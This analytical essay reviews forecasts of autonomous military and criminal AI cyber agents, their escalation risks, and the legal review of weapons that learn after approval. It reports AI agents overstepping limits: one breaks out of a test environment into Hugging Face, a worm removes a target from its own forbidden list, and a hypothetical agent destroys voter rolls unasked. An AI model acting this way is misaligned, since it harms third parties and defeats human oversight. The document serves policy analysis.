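In the cases described so far, attackers used AI agents mainly to steal data and passwords. Two forecasts argue that such agents could eventually do damage on a national scale. Both also consider what would happen if a state released an agent and then lost control of it.

### Military AI cyber agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) defines a MAICA as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, think two groups of researchers have overlooked the danger these agents pose to services such as electricity, fuel and water. AI safety researchers worry mostly about a future superintelligence, and specialists in military ethics worry about armed robots. Software that escapes human control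 doesn't need the fuel and ammunition that an escaped robot would soon run out of.

Their argument has five steps:

1. AI tools can already handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so engineers mainly have to combine them.
2. States will want such agents and will aim them at critical infrastructure, because threatening it puts pressure on an opponent.
3. Competition will push states to deploy agents before testing them fully.
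4. An agent may then break out of a laboratory or exceed its orders after release.
5. If it copies itself across many networks, defenders will have to find every copy, while an agent built to attack infrastructure continues to do so.

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar wrote that the weakest link in an attack is the last stage, when the agent decides what to do inside the network. In their invented example, a state orders its agent to disrupt a foreign election. The agent learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, so it decides on its own to destroy the electronic rolls the day before they are printed. Dubber and Lazar described a reliable system of this kind as a possibility rather than a fact.

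They also suggest that a small state without nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut the country off from the internet.

One objection is that autonomous agents are too fragile for real conflict. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion in damage without adapting. But those worms may have been reliable partly because they were simple. The Toronto worm, which did adapt, failed in most of its attempts on the machine with the flaw that WannaCry exploited.

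### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

A longer report, published in March 2026, sets a more measurable threshold. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, can run whole campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. It must perform at least as well as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend on one operation. That is the third of five levels on a RAND scale that runs from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion.

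A HACCA also has to obtain computing power and money, coordinate its copies and improve its abilities. Improvement could mean running more copies, which would make the system larger but not more competent. It could also mean rewriting the software around the model, which might make the whole system self-improving.

The HACCA forecast assumes that AI agents will continue to handle increasingly long tasks. Since these agents would replace scarce experts, states and criminals will want them. The first might cost tens of millions of dollars, so only the United States and China could build them. In an illustrative timeline, countries such as Russia and North Korea, and possibly organised criminals, follow within one to three years. Skilled individuals with a few thousand dollars follow within three to seven years. Meanwhile, hospitals and local utilities with old software and small budgets fall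 behind, and some operators may lose control of their agents.

### When such agents might arrive

The forecasters estimate a date from the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. If that length is now h and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a target H is:

t = d × log₂(H / h)

Their target is a task length of one working month, counted as 192 hours, with success in half of attempts. For software engineering, they use measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could manage tasks of 6 hours 34 minutes, and the length of task that models could manage was doubling every seven months. For cyberattacks, they use an AISI estimate of 1 hour 20 minutes for around mid-2025, doubling every eight months.

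| Starting point | Doublings needed | Months | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4.9 | 34 | Late 2028 |
| Cyberattacks | 7.2 | 57 | Spring 2030 |

The forecasters call this a rough sketch, and small changes in the assumptions move the dates by years. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2 could complete only 55-minute tasks. If a HACCA needed that reliability and progress continued at the same rate, the software date would slip to mid-2030. Reliability matters most for steps that an attacker can't repeat without alerting the target. When attackers can retry safely, cost matters more. An attempt that costs $500 and works one time in 20 costs $10,000 per success, which may still be cheaper than hiring an expert.

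The target of one person-month also seems too low for the definition, since ten people working for three months do 30 person-months of work. Reaching 30 would take another 4.9 doublings and add about three years to both dates. Copies of an agent could divide up the work, but the measurements don't cover how well they would coordinate.

However, progress has been faster than the cyberattack trend predicted. That trend implies that by May 2026 AI could complete tasks that take an expert about three and a half hours. By then, Anthropic's Mythos was succeeding in most attempts at AISI's simulated company attack, about 20 hours' work for an expert. Starting the calculation from 20 hours brings the date for month-long tasks forward to mid-2028. This is only one task, on a network without defenders, so it is weak evidence for an exact date but better evidence that the 2030 estimate was too late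 for the threshold the forecasters chose.

### How the premises have held up

The strongest new evidence is about what agents can do. Two OpenAI models broke into AISI's better-protected test network, and exploit_agent turned patches into attacks without human involvement. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports another agent designed to run a full attack unaided, though its design doesn't show that it succeeded in one. Combining the stages of an attack now looks much less speculative than it did in June 2025.

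There is also evidence that agents can exceed their instructions. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an agent taking a cybersecurity test left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue", saying the agent did what it was asked and cheated. That distinction matters for understanding the agent's behaviour, but a military commander would have a serious problem either way. The incident doesn't show that an agent could support itself for months after escaping.

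| Premise | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI can perform most stages of an attack | Laboratory tests and real intrusions | Supported |
| One system can combine the stages unaided | Full attacks in tests, partial ones in use | Partly supported |
| States will use such agents | The 2025 campaign with Claude, for spying | Supported for spying only |
| States will aim them at power, fuel and water | No confirmed public case | Conjecture |
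| Agents may exceed their orders | The Hugging Face break-in | Supported |
| An escaped agent could sustain itself | A seven-day worm experiment on a closed network | Conjecture |
| Agents will spread beyond leading states | Criminals use less capable systems | Partly supported |

Less capable systems have already spread further than the HACCA timeline might suggest. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Attackers with agents therefore don't necessarily avoid essential services. But targeting an emergency service is much easier than disabling it, and one case is weak evidence of what states will do.

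### From break-ins to national damage

In both forecasts, an agent that enters a network must still find a way to cause large-scale harm. Destroying data, as NotPetya did in 2017, is the easier route. The HACCA forecasters think an agent could prepare attacks on many organisations in one sector, such as finance, and carry them out together. They cite an estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's that a major attack on a payments system could cost the United States about $1.1 trillion over five years. That estimate assumes the attack succeeds, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to succeed.

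Physical destruction is harder because many factories have mechanical safety devices, such as pressure-relief valves, that software can't override. Attackers who used malware called Triton to get into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant were discovered because they accidentally shut the plant down twice. The Stuxnet malware destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, which delayed the programme but didn't stop it. In Ukraine, Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage than Russian hackers.

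An agent could reduce the expert labour that such attacks require, but it couldn't easily practise on a copy of the target's machinery. Ships and aircraft may be more vulnerable than factories because they often can't stop when something fails. Even so, the weakest part of both forecasts is the claim that agents will progress from attacking data to attacking machinery, and better performance on simulated office networks does little to support it.

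### How an attack could escalate

In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly warn of "flash wars," in which two sides respond to each other with increasingly dangerous actions too fast for people to oversee the escalation. Their argument combines three problems: fast attacks leave leaders less time to decide, uncertainty about the attacker may lead them to blame the wrong country, and an adaptive agent may do something its commander never intended.

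Suppose that during a crisis, country A sends an agent to disrupt country B's military communications. One of B's satellites also carries warnings of nuclear attack. The agent finds a route into the warning system and takes it because that helps complete the task. B's officers see the system fail and can't tell whether A meant to blind them, the agent went too far, or a third party is responsible. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so leaders who fear losing their own missiles can't wait days for an investigation.

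A fast attack doesn't always require a fast response. If an agent shut down hundreds of hospitals in a minute, the government could still take a month to identify the attacker, because retaliating sooner wouldn't reopen the hospitals. Leaders have to hurry only if waiting could leave them unable to respond. The escalation argument is therefore much stronger for systems connected to nuclear weapons than for civilian ones, and the HACCA forecast reaches a similar conclusion.

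It is uncertain how many nuclear systems an agent could reach. American commanders have judged the cyber threat to their current nuclear command system to be fairly small, partly because its old equipment has few connections, but modernisation is adding more.

More operations can also increase the danger, even if each agent is as careful as a human team. Suppose that one attack in 1,000 on military computers accidentally affects a nuclear system. A country that carries out 100 such attacks a year has about a 10% chance of at least one accident that year. If cheap agents raise the number of attacks to 1,000, the chance rises to 63%. Most such accidents would not lead to war.

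### Why states hold back

Rival states have attacked each other's computers for decades with very little escalation. No country treated even NotPetya as a reason for war. Attackers also have a practical reason to hold back, because an attack can harm their own country. NotPetya, which Russia created, harmed Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. An agent that chooses its own route through shared networks could make such accidents harder to predict, so a cautious state might refuse to release it.

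A state that can secretly read an opponent's messages also tends to gain more by continuing to read them than by destroying the computer and revealing itself. In one dataset of publicly attributed state operations, about 60% were espionage, 28% were disruption and 11% did more serious damage.

Secrecy also weakens Dubber and Lazar's claim that states will build agents to threaten infrastructure. To make a threat believable, a state may have to reveal enough for its opponent to fix the flaw or remove the intruder. The HACCA forecast cites research on rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which cyber operations produced political concessions only 4% of the time. A dead hand has the same problem, because it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it will work.

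Capable agents could weaken some of this restraint. A state that needs a year to get into a network will hesitate to give up that access, but one whose agent can get back in within a week may not. Restraint may also make leaders less willing to send an agent, but it gives no protection once an agent has entered the wrong system. Hotlines can help rivals explain an accident, but in 2024 the Kremlin said the one between Russia and the United States was not in use.

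### What the forecasters propose

Both forecasts recommend protecting essential services. Dubber and Lazar want operators to divide their networks, keep manual controls and store important records offline. They admit that most of this advice is old. It is also the safest investment, because manual controls at a waterworks are useful whether an autonomous agent, a human hacker or a faulty update causes the failure. The HACCA forecast also recommends public support for organisations that can't afford such measures, and funding for research on automated defence.

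To slow the spread of these agents, Dubber and Lazar say that states should not give them to proxy groups and that researchers should weigh the risks before publishing the most capable systems. The HACCA forecasters propose stronger protection for AI models and checks on buyers of computing power. These controls can gain time, but open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Checking buyers also does little against attackers who hijack someone else's access, as the agent in Poireault's report did.

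The two forecasts differ most on international agreements. Dubber and Lazar expect a ban to fail because states can hide software and inspectors can't count it as they count warheads. They also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent. The HACCA forecast calls for states to promise not to use autonomous agents against hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems. Such a promise is easier to check than a ban on possession because victims can report an attack. Investigators would still have to prove who was responsible, and the promise would do nothing about agents that states had secretly placed in those systems but not yet used.

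The HACCA forecast proposes requiring approval from a president or minister for high-risk operations, with a written assessment of the risks. A person would have to supervise, and be able to stop, any operation intended to destroy physical systems. These rules would prohibit a dead hand, whose purpose is to act when nobody is left to approve it. They would also slow other operations, so a government that expected its rivals to ignore them might be reluctant to follow them.

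The forecasters also recommend tracking agents' abilities and sharing incident reports between companies and governments. Better reporting would make the other policies easier to judge. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, for example, gave no error rate, so governments couldn't use it to estimate how much human help the next group would need.

### Whether AIs already fight each other

Wilson and Donnelly consider fully autonomous cyber warfare between AIs a major global risk but "not a current capability". They list automated intrusion detection, automatic patching and self-adapting malware as existing capabilities, and fully autonomous attack systems and agents that outmanoeuvre each other as future ones.

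The first half of 2026 mostly supported them. In April, Google's head of threat intelligence, Sandra Joyce, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed (Mitchell 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). By November the evidence had changed. Otto reports that Exploit_agent ran unattended, at least while it found and exploited flaws.

Other researchers found similar independence in tools that criminals already use. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) describes a study of ARTEX by the security company Check Point, which got a rare view of the attackers' control screens. The attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to find and exploit flaws to pursue it. Human choice of the objective doesn't make an attack less autonomous by Wilson and Donnelly's definition, which expects humans to set the goals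 and rules. Their claim that autonomous attack systems belong to the future is therefore out of date, at least for attacks on poorly defended targets.

The systems in DARPA's 2016 tournament attacked one another without human help, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later set attacking agents against defending ones.

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that two states' AI agents have fought each other without human direction, so the sceptics are still right on that narrower point. But the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for tanks or aircraft, because both governments would probably keep such an encounter secret, and perhaps neither would know that the other side's moves came from an AI.

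## Rules for weapons that change after approval

The approvals that the HACCA forecasters want for cyber agents don't exist yet, but many states must already check new weapons before using them. This legal review covers the weapon as engineers tested it. A weapon that keeps learning during use may behave differently a week later, and the approval would then no longer describe it accurately. This is mostly a problem for the future, because developers still freeze the models in combat drones and aircraft. The rules that states write now will affect how long developers keep freezing them.

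### What Article 36 requires

The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or a new "means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law, including the protocol itself, would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances".

Each state is responsible for reviewing its own weapons by its own procedure, but only a handful are known to do so. The United States never joined the protocol, but its review process is older than the protocol and unusually thorough.

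Reviewers assessing a rifle can ignore most of the law on choosing targets, because the soldier chooses them. If the weapon chooses its own targets, reviewers must also judge whether it can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and there is no agreed standard for how accurate it must be. An international tribunal expected soldiers to have a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, while at least two states require "reasonable certainty". Neither phrase can easily be converted into an error rate, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine should match a trained soldier or do better.

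Online learning makes these weapons harder to review. A frozen recognition model always gives the same answer to the same picture, but a learning model's answer also depends on which pictures it processed earlier and in what order. To approve a learning weapon only once, reviewers would have to foresee what it might meet, how each encounter would change it, and whether the changed weapon would still act lawfully. They would also have to allow for an enemy who deliberately shows it misleading things.

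### When a change needs a new review

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, but countries that review weapons generally count a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally. The ICRC's guidance likewise includes "an existing weapon that is modified in a way that alters its function". People have traditionally made such modifications, but nothing in the article excludes changes that a weapon makes to itself.

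Reviewing a weapon every time a parameter changes is impractical, since a learning system might change millions of them in a second. A more practical test is whether the change increases legal risk. A gun that learns to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle is doing the same task more efficiently, and it needs no new review if civilians are no worse off. If it learns that it hits more often when it fires at vehicles stopped beside a market, it needs a new review, because the change increases legal risk as well as accuracy. A weapon that learns to recognise ambulances more reliably is acceptable, but one that can loosen the limits its makers set should fail the first review.

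The test is sound in principle but hard to apply, because someone has to know that the risk has risen, and much of the purpose of a review is to find that out.

Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews. A state would approve the weapon for a narrow set of situations, monitor it in use and re-examine it periodically. But Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and a later review may discover unlawful behaviour only after people have died. Repeated reviews avoid this problem only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. If reviewers can vouch for only the next ten attacks, the weapon has to stop after ten until it is reviewed again.

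Repeated reviews could take a lot of work. Suppose an army has 500 drones that learn separately, and a weekly review of each takes two hours. That comes to 52,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 30 people, who would also need access to drones near the front. The army could instead have all 500 share one model and review only that, but then anything the model learned wrongly would affect every drone.

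Boulanin and Verbruggen describe research into weapons that would report their own changes so that people know a review is needed. This would help with changes the software can measure, but less with mistakes it records as successes.

### A drone that learns the wrong lesson

Suppose an army has a reusable drone that patrols a road and attacks military vehicles without an operator's approval. Testers first show it 1,000 pictures of military vehicles and 1,000 of civilian ones. It correctly identifies 900 of the military vehicles and misidentifies ten of the civilian ones as military. The army allows an error rate of up to 2% on civilian vehicles, so the drone passes with a rate of 1%, and the lawyers approve it.

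The drone then learns from its own attacks. If a vehicle burns fiercely after a hit, the software assumes it was carrying ammunition and labels the picture "military". But tankers that deliver heating fuel to villages also burn, so every tanker the drone hits by mistake enters its training data as a correct decision. The civilian vehicles it leaves alone never enter the data, so they can't correct the error.

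In a month, 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles use the road, and 90 of the civilian ones are tankers. The approved version would attack 90 military vehicles and nine civilian ones. The updated version finds 95 of the military vehicles but mistakes half of the tankers for military vehicles, while its error rate on the other 810 civilian vehicles stays at 1%. The number of civilian vehicles it attacks is now:

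0.5 × 90 + 0.01 × 810 ≈ 53

Civilian vehicles now make up 36% of the vehicles the drone attacks, up from 9%. An engineer who looked only at how many military vehicles it found would conclude that it had improved.

Repeating the original test might not reveal the problem. If only ten of its 1,000 civilian pictures showed tankers, the updated drone would misidentify about five of those and about ten of the rest. It would pass again with an error rate of 1.5%, although its error rate on the actual road is 5.9%.

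| Test or duty | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Share of military vehicles found | Rises from 90% to 95% |
| Original test on civilian vehicles | The drone still passes, at 1.5% |
| Test that matches the road's traffic | The drone fails, at 5.9% |
| Article 36 review | The approval no longer fits the weapon, and the added risk to civilians calls for a new review |
| Duty to attack only military targets | The drone hits about six times as many civilian vehicles |
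| Duty to "do everything feasible to verify" targets (Article 57) | Commanders can't rely on the tested error rate |
| Limits on time and area | The drone still meets them |

A commander who knew nothing of the change might not be guilty of a war crime, which usually requires some degree of knowledge or intent. But the state would still have to take feasible precautions, which could have included inspecting a sample of the wrecks. Once the army learned of the burned tankers, it would find it very hard to justify sending the drone out again without fixing it.

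### Limits that could make one review enough

A state could avoid repeated reviews by restricting what a weapon can learn. It could freeze target recognition and let the weapon improve only its route or aim. It could also restore the approved version after each mission, so that any errors the weapon had learned would last hours rather than months, but this would erase useful changes too.

Another way is to keep the approved model alongside the learning one and attack only when both identify a military vehicle. Learning could then make the drone more cautious than the approved model, but never less cautious. In the road example above, the drone would attack at most the nine civilian vehicles that the approved model would have attacked alone, however badly the second model learned. Reviewers could establish this limit without predicting how the second model would change.

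However, the two models together could never find more than the original 90 military vehicles. If the enemy adopted a disguise that fooled the approved model, the second model could learn to recognize the disguised vehicles, but this would have no effect. New disguises are one of the main reasons for wanting a drone to learn in the field, so the limit that best protects civilians also removes much of the military benefit of learning.

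Limits on learning do not address changes in a weapon's surroundings. If an unfamiliar type of tanker began using the road, even a completely frozen drone might start attacking it. Armies therefore need to monitor frozen weapons too, though they can be sure that the weapon itself has not changed.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules, set out in Directive 3000.09, are more detailed than Article 36. The directive dates from 2012, and its latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". "Adaptive" here describes the enemy, and the directive has no separate category for weapons that learn in use.

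A weapon must also finish its engagements within "a timeframe and geographic area" that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area was new in 2023. He concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. These limits restrict how much a learning weapon can encounter before someone checks it again, but they wouldn't have saved the tankers, which were within the permitted area and timeframe.

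The rules on retesting are more useful. After a weapon's first operational tests, "any further changes to the system" require checks that its critical safety features still work. "Each new or revised operating state" requires additional tests, which the Pentagon's testing office directs. Before the weapon is fielded, there must also be a way to detect changes in its surroundings, use and "data inputs".

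The directive's rules are not limited to changes that people make, so they appear to cover online learning. But a learning weapon might change hundreds of times during one retest, so the directive fits retraining between missions much better. It even requires proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data to correct unintended behaviour. On a strict reading, the Pentagon could field a weapon that learns online only if it had tested and approved a range of possible changes in advance.

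Most weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its "system algorithms", missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential", but it leaves unclear whether online learning counts as changing the algorithm. The drone's makers could argue that the algorithm never changed, because it always included the rule for updating itself. A lawyer could reply that the parameters determine which vehicles the drone attacks, so new parameters are in effect a new algorithm. The lawyer has the better case, since the approval is meant to control what the weapon does.

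Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior approvals. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen. Another covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would probably include many jammers. The weapons best suited to online learning might therefore be exempt from the strictest review, although the testing rules would still apply.

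The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre points out that in 2012 the officials responsible had to request a waiver together, but since 2023 any one of them can request one.

### The revision ordered in 2026

Congress has tightened oversight of these waivers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, describes an enacted provision on notification of waivers. The provision also adds provisions on legal reviews to a law from the previous year.

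On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. Public sources up to December 2026 don't show an updated text, though the Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules on AI may stay secret.

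A week after the order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the policy quickly. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision speeds up fielding, "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" or limits human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was also worried about the "compressed" schedule. These concerns are reasonable, but nobody outside the government had seen the revision, so they are not evidence of what it would contain.

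The memorandum could lead to either stricter or looser rules. It calls for faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It requires that no company or adversary be able to "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, but it has no matching rule for a system that modifies itself. The closest requirement is controllability, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". In the example of the drone on the road, that action would come after the first tankers had already burned.

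Outside analysts have concentrated on definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms, because people use labels such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon system include software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones. It points out that this software may soon make the decision to strike, even if each drone only follows orders.

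The proposal matters for weapons that change after approval. If the rules cover only the drone, an army could retrain the central software and change which vehicles its drones attack without modifying the approved drones themselves.

Legal reviews may also have to impose some of the limits that AI suppliers once set themselves. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth ordered a new policy in January 2026 under which AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated. If suppliers can't rule out uses they consider unsafe, the main remaining check is whether the government's own lawyers consider a use lawful.

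### The Red Cross and Chinese positions

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban some of these weapons. Its 2021 position calls for prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because this test depends on what people know about a weapon rather than how it works, it could rule out a frozen neural network that nobody understands and allow a learning weapon whose limits make its effects predictable. The test's weakness is that states could interpret "sufficiently" very differently.

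China addresses learning more directly. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: lethality, full autonomy, no way to stop it once started, indiscriminate killing, and evolution. Evolution means the weapon can "learn autonomously" through contact with its surroundings and expand its abilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations".

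If a weapon has to show all five features, the Chinese category is almost empty. No army has much use for a weapon that it can't stop and that kills indiscriminately, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The drone on the road would be acceptable as long as its operators could switch it off. If evolution alone were enough, the category would be much wider, but the drone might still fall outside it. The drone gained no new function and only became worse at telling vehicles apart, which is an expected failure for such software.

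The ICRC's test works better in this case. Nobody in the army could have explained why the drone had begun to attack tankers, and the approved error rate no longer predicted its effects. But the army might have believed in good faith that the drone was predictable because it had passed its tests, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would also need testing rules.

### The Geneva talks

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block them. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

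A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support at the start of the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened as delegates tried to win over the two countries. "Protocol" became "instrument", but at about two in the morning the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. The final wording commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favors a treaty, but the changes in wording support Løvold's view that the result is non-committal.

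A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. The agreed phrase leaves open how the instrument will treat weapons that modify themselves. Now that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" have been removed, supporters of a rule on online learning will first have to argue that the instrument should forbid anything at all.

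Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that make targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

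Russia's legal argument is partly right. Letting a machine choose the target doesn't make an attack on a civilian fuel tanker any more lawful, and Article 36 already requires parties to the protocol to review new weapons. But existing law doesn't settle when a learned change makes a weapon new, or how many errors are too many. A treaty could settle both questions, but only if it added to existing law. Some of the drafts in November would mainly have "clarified" or "codified" that law.

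A treaty would also be hard to enforce because states can hide software, as Dubber and Lazar point out about cyber agents. Inspectors would need a drone's update records to tell whether its model is frozen or still learning, and armies guard those records closely. Voluntary norms have the same problem, and states can ignore them without breaking any law.

Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as states did with the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons,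 two of the main developers would remain free to field weapons that learn.

### Whether the rules reach cyberweapons

Directive 3000.09 excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The wider definition that CSIS proposes would cover military hacking agents only if the Pentagon also removed that exclusion. Memorandum NSPM-11 applies its requirements for reliable and controllable AI to all the AI that American national security agencies adopt, but it sets no test for an agent that changes its methods during an attack.

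Article 36 is broader, because "means or method of warfare" can include software that a state intends to use in an armed conflict. A military agent designed to shut down an enemy's power grid should therefore get a legal review. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude probably fell outside the article because it was peacetime spying. Criminals who run a system like exploit_agent are subject to ordinary criminal law, but nobody reviews their tools in advance.

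The Geneva talks are less likely to help because they concern conventional weapons that select and attack targets. States that couldn't agree to "negotiate" about armed drones have little reason to add computer attacks to the agenda.

If a state did review a cyber agent, its testers could run the software thousands of times on imitation networks at little cost, an advantage over reviewers of missiles. They would still have to show that the agent stays within its limits on a real network. The Toronto worm removed an address from its own list of forbidden targets while its model's parameters stayed fixed. A rule that required a new review only when a system's parameters changed would not have covered this change, even though a weapon that loosens its own limits should fail review.
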